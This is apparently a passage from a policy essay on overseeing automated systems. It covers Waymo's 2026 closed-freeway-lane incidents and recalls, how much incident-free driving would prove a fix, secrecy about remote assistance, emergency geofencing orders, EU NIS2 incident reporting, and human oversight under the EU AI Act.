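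It did not prevent eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, which the company's next filing lists, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). These presumably include the three cars that drove into a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. On 6 November Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones.

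Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back while crews clear debris or an accident. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a driver who has never seen one can work out what the police want, although no sign or fixed rule covers it. The lack of a rule makes the manoeuvre hard for software to handle and hard for a regulator to test, since the next officer may improvise something else.

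*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, but that the order did not become public until the 17th. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, though no regulator had ordered it to, so road workers in Phoenix or Miami were relying on the company's caution.

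On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned people directing traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished the repair for that problem on 6 November. By the end of the month it had no repair for the closed-lane problem, apart from keeping the cars off freeways.

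| Problem | First incident in the filing | Repair installed | Recall filed | Evidence about the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 5–17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | Further incidents by January 2026; NHTSA's query from 6 November 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Further incidents from October |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | None by 30 November | 19 November 2026 | None yet |

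Keeping cars away from a hazard is the quickest remedy, but it works only if the company knows where the hazard will be. That makes it easier to keep cars off freeways than off flooded roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed for a flooded lane on a fast road but didn't stop. By 20 April the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA told it to amend the filing because it had not described a lasting remedy. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the interim limits had been too loose.

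### How long proof takes

Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable, and a simple calculation shows why this could take a while.

Eight incidents in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November is one every 4.6 days. Suppose Waymo installs a repair and the cars return to the same amount of freeway driving. The DMV would need about four weeks without an incident to be 95% confident that the repair had at least halved the rate, and about four and a half months to be equally confident that it had cut the rate at least tenfold.

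Even this is optimistic, because it treats the incidents as independent. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, probably because many of them met the same kind of closure that night. A month without incidents may only mean that road crews placed their cones in a way the software could handle. Counting varied closures would be better than counting days. Engineers similarly count trials when they test a fallback.

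The ban stops Waymo from collecting this evidence with empty cars, but the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This is a sensible way to gather it if the specialists stay attentive. When a specialist takes over near a closure, engineers have to estimate what the car would have done next, and the DMV should ask to see those estimates along with the successes.

In June, Waymo's cars returned to freeways only nine days after the update began. Waymo may have tested the software thoroughly beforehand, but nine days of driving could not have shown much. A gradual return would have been a reasonable alternative. If a tenth of the fleet had used freeways for the first few months, the same fault would probably have put fewer cars into construction zones, though it would also have taken longer to appear.

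### A low crash rate and a recurring defect

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over the same number of miles.

Outsiders can check the number of Waymo's crashes against its reports to NHTSA. A comparable crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish, because researchers have to find drivers on similar roads and estimate how many crashes people never report. Waymo's own staff have written much of the published research, some of it in peer-reviewed journals. Insurance claims offer a partly separate check. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. But Waymo employees co-wrote the study, and it predates the company's public freeway service.

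Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a self-driving fleet is safer than human drivers. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, argues that a good average safety record is not enough if a company's cars drive negligently in particular situations or shift risk onto particular people.

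The closed-lane incidents support his point. Waymo gives over half a million rides a week, so the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November amount to about one in 260,000 rides. None involved a collision, so none appears in a crash rate. Passengers on the other rides may well have been safer than with a human driver, but the danger falls mostly on road workers, who have only cones to protect them and did not choose to take part.

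The number of incidents also grows with the fleet. If Waymo expands from 4,000 cars to the 20,000 it plans and nothing else changes, 11 incidents in 40 days would become 55. The company could truthfully report that its incident rate had not risen, even though road crews would encounter five times as many cars in closed lanes. A regulator needs both the rate and the number of incidents, and should act on a repeated defect even if the overall crash rate is excellent.

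### What companies keep secret

Most of what a regulator knows about a fleet comes from the company that runs it, and the public knows less. NHTSA's crash-reporting order lets a company claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Tesla withheld its written accounts until May 2026, so for ten months the public data on one of its cars hitting a fence in Austin did not show that a person had been driving it remotely.

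So when Tesla skipped Senator Markey's question about such crashes, his staff could not find the answer in the public reports. When the accounts appeared, they described where a car went, who was steering and what it hit, and contained little that a rival could copy. It is hard to see why a company should be able to hide these facts about a crash on a public road.

The refusal of seven companies to say how often people assist their cars is harder to judge. Competitors and investors could use the number of requests per mile to estimate how mature the software is. The rate could also mislead them, because a cautious company may program its cars to request help more often. For years California published how often safety drivers took over from test cars, but the figures were hard to compare because companies counted differently. If people treated a low published rate as a sign of quality, companies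 would have a reason to make their cars request help less often, even when they should request it.

These are good reasons not to publish a league table, but they do little to justify withholding the figures from everyone. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and was preparing a bill with "robust reporting requirements". The agency could collect the full figures in confidence, using common definitions, and publish those most relevant to safety: how often an assistant's answer was wrong, how often the car acted on it, and how long cars waited during the worst hour of the year. None of these figures would reveal how the software works.

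Trade secrecy exists to protect knowledge that a company has paid to develop. A record of the company's wrong answers is not that kind of knowledge, even though the company has a commercial interest in avoiding the bad publicity they bring.

### Orders from the fire brigade

A fire crew may have only minutes to act, far less than the weeks over which regulators work. Since 1 July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to staff an emergency telephone line and to fit each car with a two-way voice link, so that an officer beside the car can speak to the company. The DMV's rules give companies 30 seconds to answer emergency officials. During the San Francisco power cut, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes.

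Officials can also send the company an "emergency geofencing" message that marks out an area on a map. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave the area or stay out of it. This gives emergency services some control over where the cars go, whereas previously they had to phone the company and ask.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so the area may take longer to clear, and a stuck car won't leave at all. In the December power cut, an order to leave might even have made things worse by sending cars through more junctions without working traffic lights. Crews therefore still need a way to move a car by hand. The messages also need strong authentication, because anyone who could forge one could empty a district of robotaxis or keep them out.

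### Incident reports for networks

Networks seldom need a permit that a regulator can restrict street by street, so European law relies more on reporting. The NIS2 directive of 2022 applies to organisations that run services, mostly medium-sized and large ones, in 18 sectors including energy, transport, health, water, postal services and digital infrastructure. Product rules such as the Cyber Resilience Act cover what manufacturers sell.

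It covers the other systems unevenly. It applies to shipping companies but not to the individual vessels they operate. On the roads, it covers traffic management authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, but it does not clearly cover robotaxi firms. It more clearly covers a parcel company's warehouse than a clothing retailer's.

An organisation must report a "significant" incident in stages:

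1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, an early warning that states whether the organisation suspects a malicious act.
2. Within 72 hours, a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact.
3. Within a month of that notification, a final report on the likely cause and the remedies.

Under the detailed rules for cloud companies, an incident counts as significant if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, whether or not an attack caused it. Reporting in stages suits outages like Cloudflare's in November 2025, when engineers took over two hours to be confident that the fault was their own. With a one-hour deadline, the company would have reported a suspected attack.

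The reports go to a national authority or a national response team, which can warn other countries and, if necessary, the public. Authorities can also order audits and fine the most important organisations up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These measures don't restore a failed network. Their value depends on whether the authority spots a weakness that several companies share, which outsiders can't easily judge because the reports are not normally public. Similar uncertainty remained when China ended the freeze on robotaxi permits that followed the Wuhan stoppage.

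### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

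Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

The requirement that human overseers have "authority" could be the most useful part of Article 26. The engineer with 120 proposed changes to approve in a shift could formally refuse any of them, but she would lack that authority if her employer punished her for refusing. Neither article sets a maximum workload or a minimum time for each decision, so an inspector would have to argue that the oversight was not effective. Warning her about automation bias would not help much, since training and instructions have failed to prevent it in experiments.

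The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's recitals give the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An AI agent that reconfigures the centre's servers could cause a much larger outage, yet it may not count as a safety component. The recitals also exclude components used only for cybersecurity. Under employment, the list includes software that assigns warehouse work according to an employee's behaviour. Driverless cars and ships' equipment come under their own product laws, as machinery now does.

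These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. That justified some delay, but the Act generally exempts systems already in use before its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private water company that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 may therefore run it for years without having to meet either article.
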